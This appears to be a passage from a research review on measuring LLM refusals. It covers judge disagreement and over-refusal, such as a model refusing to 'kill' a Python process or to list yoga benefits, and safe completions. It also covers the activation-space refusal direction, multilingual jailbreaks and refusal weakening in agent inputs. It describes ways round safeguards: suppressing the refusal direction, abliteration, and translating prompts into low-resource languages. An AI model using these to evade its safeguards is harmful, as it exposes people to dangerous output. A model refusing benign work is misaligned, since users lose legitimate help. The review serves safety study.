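The 97% partly reflects a poor scorer. It uses ChatGLM2-6B, a small and old model, and it also rated nearly every reply to the other benchmarks' prompts unsafe. But the other four scorers still give figures from 12% to 45% for identical replies. None of them is obviously wrong, because they apply different definitions of harm.

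Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the two sources of disagreement by calculating how much the share of unsafe replies varied when they swapped one component and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for swapping scorers and 0.099 for swapping prompts. Scorers mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and they call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive". The design also can't show which part of a scorer matters most, since the judge model, instructions and threshold all change together.

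Different benchmarks ranked the models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but on privacy the correlation was only 0.29. Many of the disputed replies discussed a sensitive subject without giving usable instructions. Some scorers penalise such replies and others accept them.

Judge models agree much more about refusals than about harm. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* had two of them label the replies of 21 open models. Their estimates of how often each model refused harmless requests correlated at 0.990, but their estimates of how often it produced harmful output correlated at 0.356. One judge found harmful output in 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to toxic prompts, and the other in 1.12%. The closer agreement on refusals is an argument for counting them.

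Such agreement depends on a competent judge, though. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a search for stock refusal phrases with the verdicts of a judge. The search overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate (32.8%, against the judge's 20.9%) because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. It understated the rate for Anthropic's Opus 5 (7.0%, against 11.5%) because that model refuses in a more conversational style. These results are for English, and a judge may do worse in other languages.

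A refusal may not come from the model, because companies also run separate classifiers that block requests and filters that check finished replies. On a set of difficult harmless requests, Opus 5's classifier blocked 17.4% and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier produced about 74% of what a benchmark would report as the model's refusals. Counting both is reasonable when judging whether the service is safe, but the total is a poor measure of what safety training did to the model.

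### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Even a perfect judge can't say how often a failure would occur in use. To estimate that, Yu and colleagues weight failures to refuse by how often people make such requests:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

The prevalence comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude 3 Haiku's results for self-harm and hate follow from the inputs, but the paper also gives results for two other categories, and both are wrong:

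| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Correct product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The table in the main text seems to have swapped the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence while leaving the prevalences in place. An appendix to the paper lists refusal rates of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, and with those rates the formula gives 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence.

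With the appendix's figures, Claude 3 Haiku would fail to refuse about 1,150 sexual requests and 120 violent ones per 100,000 queries. The general point still holds, because two similar refusal rates lead to a tenfold difference in exposure. But the main text wrongly lists violence, instead of sexual content, as the category with high exposure.

The formula also has the same problems as the refusal rate. It counts every unrefused request as a failure, even if the model answered it safely, and it ignores severity. The estimate for sexual content is about a thousand times the one for self-harm, but a single bad reply to a suicidal person could matter more than any number of erotic stories. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that harm need not be proportional to the number of failures, and that WildChat's users may not be typical.

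### Refusing harmless requests

HarmBench contains no harmless requests, so it can't detect when a model wrongly refuses them, an error called over-refusal. In an example from *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, someone asked how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program, and Llama-2 replied that it couldn't advise on harming any living being, including a Python process.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, shows why researchers need both error rates. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that accept pictures. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones, and let $z$ convert each share into the matching point on a normal curve. The standard definitions are

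$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The first number, $d'$, measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The second, $c$, measures the model's threshold for refusing, and a lower value means it refuses more harmful and harmless requests alike.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Then $d'$ is 3.3 and $c$ is 0. A second model also refuses 95% of harmful requests but 40% of harmless ones, so its $d'$ is only 1.9. Both models would get the same score on HarmBench. Now suppose the first model's developer lowers $c$ to −0.7 without improving $d'$. The model will refuse 99% of harmful requests, which looks like progress on a safety benchmark, but it will also refuse 17% of harmless ones.

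Researchers dispute whether real models face this tradeoff. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful output on OR-Bench, which consists mainly of harmless requests that look risky. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of harmless requests and produced harmful output for only 0.16% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B hardly ever refused a harmless request but produced harmful output for 29.7% of toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures, refusing 40.7% of harmless requests and producing harmful output for 11.7% of toxic ones.

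By contrast, Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse relationship between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Airavata explains some of the conflict. Without it, the correlation in the published OR-Bench figures is about −0.38. Desai and colleagues use rank correlation, which is about −0.31 for the same figures with Airavata included. With so few models, the true correlation could be zero in either case. The studies also measured different things, since a model can avoid harmful output without refusing. There is probably a tradeoff, but Qwen's results suggest that a developer can do well on both counts.

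Over-refusal affects some users more than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 100,000 ordinary English prompts from WildChat, and the models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of them. A few of those prompts may have deserved a refusal. Biologists are likely to be refused much more often. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent models biological research prompts at several levels of risk, and three models refused more than half of the prompts at the lowest level, "benign", which the researchers had written as legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts but only 51.9% of the riskier, borderline ones.

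### Safe completions

Developers call subjects like biology dual use because the same question can come from a student or an attacker. Forcing a model to either answer or refuse works badly for such questions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows this with two versions of a question about igniting fireworks. Both ask for the same technical details, but one sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutral version in full and refused the other outright. Its safety training had taught it to judge the intention behind a request, and users can change how their intention appears by rewording the request.

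For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method that judges the reply. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each reply earns a reward of

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. With invented numbers, a full answer to a dangerous question might have $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, which earns nothing. A bare refusal might have $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.6, so training favours it. A reply can also count as helpful if it points the user towards something safe.

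Yuan and colleagues compared the old and new methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled experiment with two otherwise identical models, the new method made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same elsewhere. On openly malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark. The human ratings are better evidence. Reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% of the old model's, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%.

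The failures also became milder. On prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, and OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models. In the controlled experiment, failures on malicious requests for help with illegal acts rose slightly, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional ones were mostly minor.

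*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research, beyond OpenAI's, on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. As developers succeed at this, refusal rates become less informative, since a model could become safer and more useful while its refusal rate fell. A program that searches for refusal phrases would count a safe completion as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse. In *RefusalBench*, the overall refusal rate was 30.2% when only clear refusals counted, and 47.3% when partial answers and failures to respond counted as well.

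### What a crude score can still do

A defender of the refusal rate could reply that even a crude measure is good enough to pick out very unsafe models, and the crossed experiment supports this. Three of its 13 models had been "abliterated", or altered to stop them refusing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which rated almost everything unsafe, and ranked the models under each remaining combination of prompts and scorer. Two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe, and Gemma-2-9B was always among the three safest. Stewart and colleagues also accept that an average over different behaviours can rank models by overall safety, and that a saturated dataset may still work for weaker models.

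The scores are much less reliable for models that are neither very safe nor very unsafe. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places in the ranking of 13, depending on the combination, and a medical one moved across six. A hospital or bank choosing between such models could reverse its decision by switching benchmarks. The three saturated HELM datasets barely separate the top models. None of these scores covers what an agent does after it replies, and an agent can refuse in words and still carry out the action.

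## The refusal direction, from English chat to other languages and to agents

Researchers have also used the default setup to study what happens inside a model when it refuses. Much of this work builds on a 2024 finding, which later studies extended to other languages and to agents.

### The finding in English chat

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each of the model's layers adjusts these lists in turn. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

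Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared where harmful and harmless requests end up in this space. They took 128 harmful instructions from AdvBench, HarmBench and two similar collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. They ran both sets through 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They recorded activations at the tokens between the request and the reply, where the model has read everything but written nothing. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

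$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}(t)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$ at a given layer and token, and $\mathbf{r}$ is an arrow from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Any prompt can then get a score for how far it lies along the arrow:

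$$s(t) = \frac{\mathbf{x}(t)\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}$$

Suppose that activations had only two numbers and that there were four prompts:

| Invented prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Harmful B | (6, 7) | 9.2 |
| Harmless A | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| Harmless B | (3, 1) | 2.6 |

The harmful average is (5, 6) and the harmless average is (2, 2), so $\mathbf{r}$ is (3, 4), which has length 5. The score of a prompt is therefore 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful prompts average 7.8 and the harmless ones 2.8, a gap of 5.

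A gap like this could be a side effect of some other difference between the two sets, so Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction affects behaviour. They calculated a candidate direction for every layer and every token position after the request, then used 32 further prompts of each kind to choose the most effective one. Suppressing that direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

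Arditi and colleagues called their paper an existence proof and warned that the result might not hold for other models. They also left open what the direction represents. It is calculated by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, not refusals with answers, so it might represent "harm" or "danger" as much as refusal.

### One direction or several

Even in English chat, more than one direction can control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found families of directions, spanning up to five dimensions, that all control refusal. Some were independent, in the sense that suppressing one barely changed how strongly another showed up in the activations. The effect on refusal got weaker with each independent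 direction they added, so the first few may account for most of it.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, again subtracted averages, but separately for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusing to help with a crime, asking for missing information, and saying that a task is beyond the model's abilities. They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

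These results are compatible with the 2024 experiment, which showed that one direction is enough to control refusal in the models tested. Other components could still contribute to refusal, and if they do, a change of conditions might affect some components but not others.

### Transfer across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues machine-translated the English prompts into 13 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. They tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on 572 harmful requests per language.

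Suppressing the refusal direction calculated from English prompts made the models comply with many more harmful requests in every language. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked too, both in English and in the other languages. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel.

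The "safety-aligned" languages in the title are those in which the models already refuse reliably. Yoruba isn't one of them. With its activations unmodified, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, against 1.9% in English. The English refusal direction still had some effect in Yoruba. In Gemma-2-9B, suppressing it raised compliance from 57% to 87%, and strengthening it lowered compliance to 28%.

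Even if the direction is shared, harmful requests get through in some languages. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together outside English. In the toy example, suppose translation moves the harmful average to (3.8, 4.4) and the harmless one to (3.2, 3.6). The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as before, but the gap in scores has shrunk from 5 to 1. If individual prompts vary as much as they did in English, some harmful ones now score below harmless ones.

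They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in the four other languages they reported. English also had the highest score in the other two models. The requests that got through tended to lie between the harmful and harmless groups, which fits the explanation.

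But the silhouette scores don't explain which languages are the least safe. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, although the model complied with only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that is poorly separated from the harmless ones, which raises the score. Some of the separation may also have come from topic, because their harmless prompts were about different things from their harmful ones.

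Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, dealt with that problem by pairing each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar length and structure. They translated the pairs and trained small classifiers to tell from the activations of three models whether a request was harmful. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the classifiers still did well, even where the models often complied. The activations contained the information that a request was harmful, but it didn't register strongly enough along the refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers' accuracy fell towards chance in the later layers, so in those languages the models seem to lose the information itself.

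Ifebi and colleagues also tested whether more than one refusal direction transfers to other languages. Along the main direction, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-7B was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gaps were 2.8 and 0.75. For the next four directions, the average gap outside English was close to zero or negative. The search rewarded directions that worked in other languages, so the failure of those four is more convincing and the success of the main one slightly less convincing.

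### Weakening in agent-formatted inputs

Besides the user's request, an agent's input usually contains a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and a specification of each tool. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, compared a chat input with an agent input while keeping the request and the model the same. They used 400 harmful requests, each paired with a minimally rewritten harmless version. They calculated the direction from 70% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

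Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

| Direction calculated from | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Chat inputs | Chat inputs | 0.927 |
| Agent inputs | Agent inputs | 0.834 |
| Chat inputs | Agent inputs | 0.740 |

The second row shows that harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart in agent inputs, even with a direction made for those inputs. The further drop in the third row suggests that the best direction has also changed. In the toy example, suppose the average difference for agent inputs were (5, 0). This is as long as the original (3, 4), but the cosine similarity between the two is 0.6, so the chat direction would pick up only 3 of the 5 units. The model's refusals of harmful requests also fell from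 58% to 3%.

Pan and colleagues then added the parts of the agent input one at a time, always using the direction from chat:

| Input | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| With the agent's role added | 0.916 | 0.894 | 0.933 |
| With instructions for using tools added too | 0.885 | 0.863 | 0.891 |
| With tool specifications added too | 0.815 | 0.786 | 0.740 |
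| Same, but specifications as plain text | 0.898 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Same, but specifications with nonsense words | 0.827 | 0.770 | 0.776 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent input | 0.904 | 0.867 | 0.916 |

Tool specifications caused the largest drop, about 0.10, almost three times as much as the tool-use instructions. Pan and colleagues report an average drop of 0.136, but they measure it from plain chat, so it includes the effect of the earlier additions.

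The format of the specifications mattered more than their content. Developers normally write them as a schema, a structured block of code with brackets, named fields and data types. Rewriting the same information as plain text reversed most or all of the loss the specifications caused. Replacing the meaningful words with nonsense while keeping the schema had little effect. Pan and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to associate schemas with taking action, but they didn't test that explanation.

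They tested whether the change in activations affects behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, counteracting the average shift caused by the schema format raised refusals of harmful agent requests from 5% to 47.5%. Doubling the strength mostly produced garbled output. They also built a safeguard in which the model first judges the request with the tools described in plain text, and only then sees the schema. Across four models, it raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, from 23.8% to 70.6%. With the schema left in, the average was 45.0%, although GPT-5.4 mini refused more often with that version.

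Llama-3.1-8B may be an unusually bad case. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on eight models with requests from AgentHarm. It uses what it calls a harm direction, calculated in the same way as the refusal direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of the chat direction fell from 0.947 on chat inputs to 0.809 on tool inputs. In the other seven models it fell by only 0.03 to 0.09.

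Rodríguez and colleagues therefore give a somewhat different explanation, which is that the models still represent the harm when tools are present but need a higher harm score before they refuse. Refusals differed most for the requests with the lowest harm scores, which the models tended to refuse in chat but carry out with tools. The two explanations can both be right, since a weaker signal and a higher threshold would each reduce refusals.

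If a weaker signal were the main cause, restoring it should bring back most refusals. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models. The signal was weaker with tools in four of them, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. But restoring it to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma-3-27B, almost always because the model stopped calling tools at all.

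Their study also only partly reproduced the 2024 result. Suppressing the direction in ordinary chat made three of the models refuse less, but Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B refused more. The directions they used may be the problem. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer with the largest gap between the averages, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose by the effect on behaviour. Only one of the five directions Gupta and colleagues chose passed the 2024 paper's check for side effects on harmless prompts.

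### Comparing the two transfers

In at least some chat models, adding a block of code to an English prompt changed the refusal direction more than translating the prompt into Thai did, even though translation changes the vocabulary, grammar and script. The direction had stayed similar across languages, so in mid-2025 it would have been reasonable to think it was a general feature of chat models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for different languages were roughly parallel, but Rodríguez and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.22 between the directions for chat and tool inputs. For the other models they tested, the similarity ranged from 0.22 to 0.71.

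The results for languages and agents differ less sharply than success and failure. Wang and colleagues mainly changed the direction and counted refusals, while Pan and colleagues mainly measured how well it separated harmful from harmless requests. By that second measure, the gap between the two kinds of request shrank in other languages as well as in agents. However, the direction itself stayed roughly the same across languages but turned, sometimes sharply, when tools were added. The results across languages didn't predict this turn because translation doesn't change the input's format. None of the three agent studies varied the language, so they don't show what happens to the direction when an agent gets a request in Yoruba.

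## Refusal tests outside English

The weak refusals in Yoruba fit a pattern first reported in 2023, when two studies found that OpenAI's chat models refused less often in low-resource languages. The gap is now small or even reversed in some leading models but remains wide in small open ones.

### The 2023 studies

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench into 12 languages, then sent them to GPT-4 without any jailbreak. They translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand. The table shows English, two of the better-resourced languages and all four low-resource ones.

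| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 79% is the share of instructions that got through in at least one of the four low-resource languages, while the average success rate across the four was 35%. The 79% is the right number for an attacker with a translation program, who can keep switching languages, but the success rate for someone who writes only in Guarani was 16%. A low refusal rate didn't always mean many harmful answers. GPT-4 refused hardly any of the Hmong requests, but it often just identified the language or translated the request into English.

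Machine translation may have garbled some of these requests. For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. They published the result as MultiJail, which later studies reused. Google Translate turned the replies into English, and GPT-4 then judged them.

| Share of replies judged unsafe | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
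|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese (high-resource) | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Arabic, Korean, Thai (medium-resource) | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese (low-resource) | 14.9% | 10.2% |

The two studies used the same version of GPT-4 and got similar results in Bengali (13.3% and 12.7%), despite using different prompts and translators. But the trend is less smooth than it looks in the table. ChatGPT's unsafe rate in Bengali was 28.3%, and without Bengali, ChatGPT's average for low-resource languages would be about 8.3%, below the figure for Arabic, Korean and Thai. The label "low-resource" is also imprecise, since Yong and colleagues class Bengali as mid-resource.

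Deng and colleagues then combined each prompt with a popular jailbreak written in English. GPT-4's unsafe rate rose from 1.0% to 28.3% in English, and from 6.0% to 40.7% on average in the other nine languages. The jailbreak's effect was therefore about 7 percentage points larger outside English, while for ChatGPT this interaction was close to zero. Adding the separate effects of language and jailbreak would have predicted ChatGPT's combined rate well but underestimated GPT-4's, although both models came from the same company.

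### Leading models in 2025 and 2026

In some recent models the gap has reversed. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran MultiJail on the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, collecting ten replies to each prompt. They counted each model separately at each level of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Of these, 22 did worst in English, but 16 of those were versions of Grok, which gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The reversal therefore occurred mostly in one developer's models, and GPT models still often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

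Mixing languages within a prompt doesn't seem to help an attacker much against OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that the model refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in nine language configurations, including some with Chinese and Spanish.

MultiJail has no language as small as Igala, which has about two million speakers in Nigeria. In *LSR* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala. The test had only 14 prompts per language, so the order of the African languages could easily be due to chance. The drop from English to Igala probably isn't. A small gap on MultiJail therefore doesn't rule out a large one in languages it leaves out.

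### A test by several governments

In January 2026, a group of government bodies published *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a test of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested the models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. In most of these languages, the models answered about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks.

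People with expertise in each language judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and no language fell more than about 10 to 15 points below English. Vij and colleagues say that safeguards outside English "lag slightly behind", which is a generous description of the larger gaps. If 90% of a model's English replies were acceptable, a 15-point drop would raise its failures from 10% to 25%.

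The lag was also uneven. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model replied acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored lower than other languages, by as much as 14 points compared with the best of them. Japanese and Korean have far more text available than Kiswahili, so a shortage of text can't explain the whole pattern. The results come from a single run of each test. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so they also describe an older generation of models than the publication date suggests.

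### African languages and Somali

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence on African languages for newer models. Its dataset has about 2,000 prompts for each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Half the prompts are harmful and half harmless. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the replies to a sample of the prompts. The safety rating rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so it isn't a refusal rate.

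| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap runs from 2 points in the best model to 44 in the worst. The judge comes from the same company as the best model and may have favored it, but that bias wouldn't explain why Gemini also has a small gap and Llama a very large one. More training can narrow the gap. When Azime and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on their data, its safety score in the African languages rose from 50.3 to 68.7.

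Given Llama's low score for language quality, it is unclear whether such models are unsafe in these languages or just can't speak them. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026), a smaller study, looks at this more closely. It tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali, and on 50 harmless ones in Somali.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, English | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali | Harmless Somali requests answered helpfully |
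|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 0% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 17% | 4% | 91% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 32% |

Llama's refusal rate fell by 93 points, but its attack success rate rose by only 12. Aya refused far less in Somali and also did less harm. Most of the replies that replaced refusals were gibberish, off-topic or in the wrong language. Gemma had the smallest refusal gap, yet it may be the most dangerous of the four in Somali because its Somali is the best. Dahir reread the 30 Somali replies that counted as compliance and found only nine coherent passages in Somali, all written by Gemma.

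### Averages and worst cases

The African scores above are averages over ten languages, and an average can hide a language in which a model fails badly. In their 2025 review, Yong and colleagues demonstrate this with an older table of harmlessness scores, where 100 is best. They added each model's lowest score to the published averages:

| Model | Average | Lowest score | Language of the lowest score |
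|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 | Bengali |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Llama-2 | 77.5 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 | Bengali |

Vicuna, an early open chat model, scored at least 83 in six languages, including English (94.0), Chinese and Spanish. It scored 43.4 in Arabic, 36.8 in Hindi and 18.4 in Bengali. Its average of 69.3 isn't close to its score in any of the ten languages. The choice of summary statistic can also change which model ranks first, since ChatGPT has the better average but PaLM-2 scores better in its worst language.

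Averages are even less reliable when models are tested on different sets of languages. Llama-2 has no scores for Arabic and Bengali, two of Vicuna's three worst languages, so its average covers only eight. On those eight, Vicuna would average 78.9 and beat Llama-2.

The lowest score has drawbacks too. Adding languages to a test can lower the score but never raise it, and with few prompts it may be low only by chance. A table with a row for each language avoids both problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends reporting results by language and type of harm instead of as a single total.

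### Translation, judges and comprehension

Even a separate score for each language may not measure safety. Translation might have changed the request's meaning, the judge might be less accurate in that language, or the model might not have understood the request.

Human translations contain errors, as machine translations do. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts. The speakers rated 40 of 945 translations poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. One translation had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". A harmless answer to such a question can still be scored as unsafe. These errors explain some of the most extreme results for single prompts, but overall, translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in another language.

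The other studies handled translation with varying care. Vij and colleagues had native speakers validate a mix of human and machine translations, and Azime and colleagues had them correct machine translations. Dahir verified the Somali prompts by himself. He also points out that models may have seen the English originals, which come from HarmBench and AdvBench, during training. If so, part of the gap could reflect familiarity with the English test.

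Translation can also make a model look safer by weakening a jailbreak. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had professionals translate into Korean elaborate jailbreaks that their team had refined on mainly American models. Across 14 models, harm scores were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English. When the same requests were made in one or two plain sentences, the average difference shrank to about 1 point, but its direction varied between models. The five closed models from American companies complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, while five open models from American, Chinese and French developers complied 6 points more often. Whether Korean looks safer than English therefore depends on the model and the style of the request.

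Judge models add errors that can be as large as the gaps they are supposed to measure. In the government exercise, the judge model disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common cause was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted. Vij and colleagues used the human labels for their main results, so these mistakes don't affect the acceptability rates. A study that relied on the judge alone would have missed some of the failures.

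Lee and colleagues compared 14 judge models with human labels, and 13 agreed with people less on translated Korean prompts than on the English originals. For Claude Opus 4.5, agreement fell from 0.80 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Lee and colleagues used a panel of three judges and checked that their main result held with human labels. The 2023 studies avoided judging replies in other languages by translating them all into English, though this brings back the risk of translation errors.

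Some judge models leave many harmful prompts unrated. When Azime and colleagues tested judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to rate 5% of the harmful prompts in English and 36% of those in African languages. Claude Fable 5 failed on 63% and 71%, respectively. Dropping those cases would skew a comparison, since the remaining prompts would probably be the milder ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.1% of either group, so they chose it. Human reviewers then agreed with at least 87% of its labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, but they did not check the other seven languages.

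A search for refusal phrases could miss refusals in languages other than English. Vij and colleagues note that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid a flat "no", which would be impolite.

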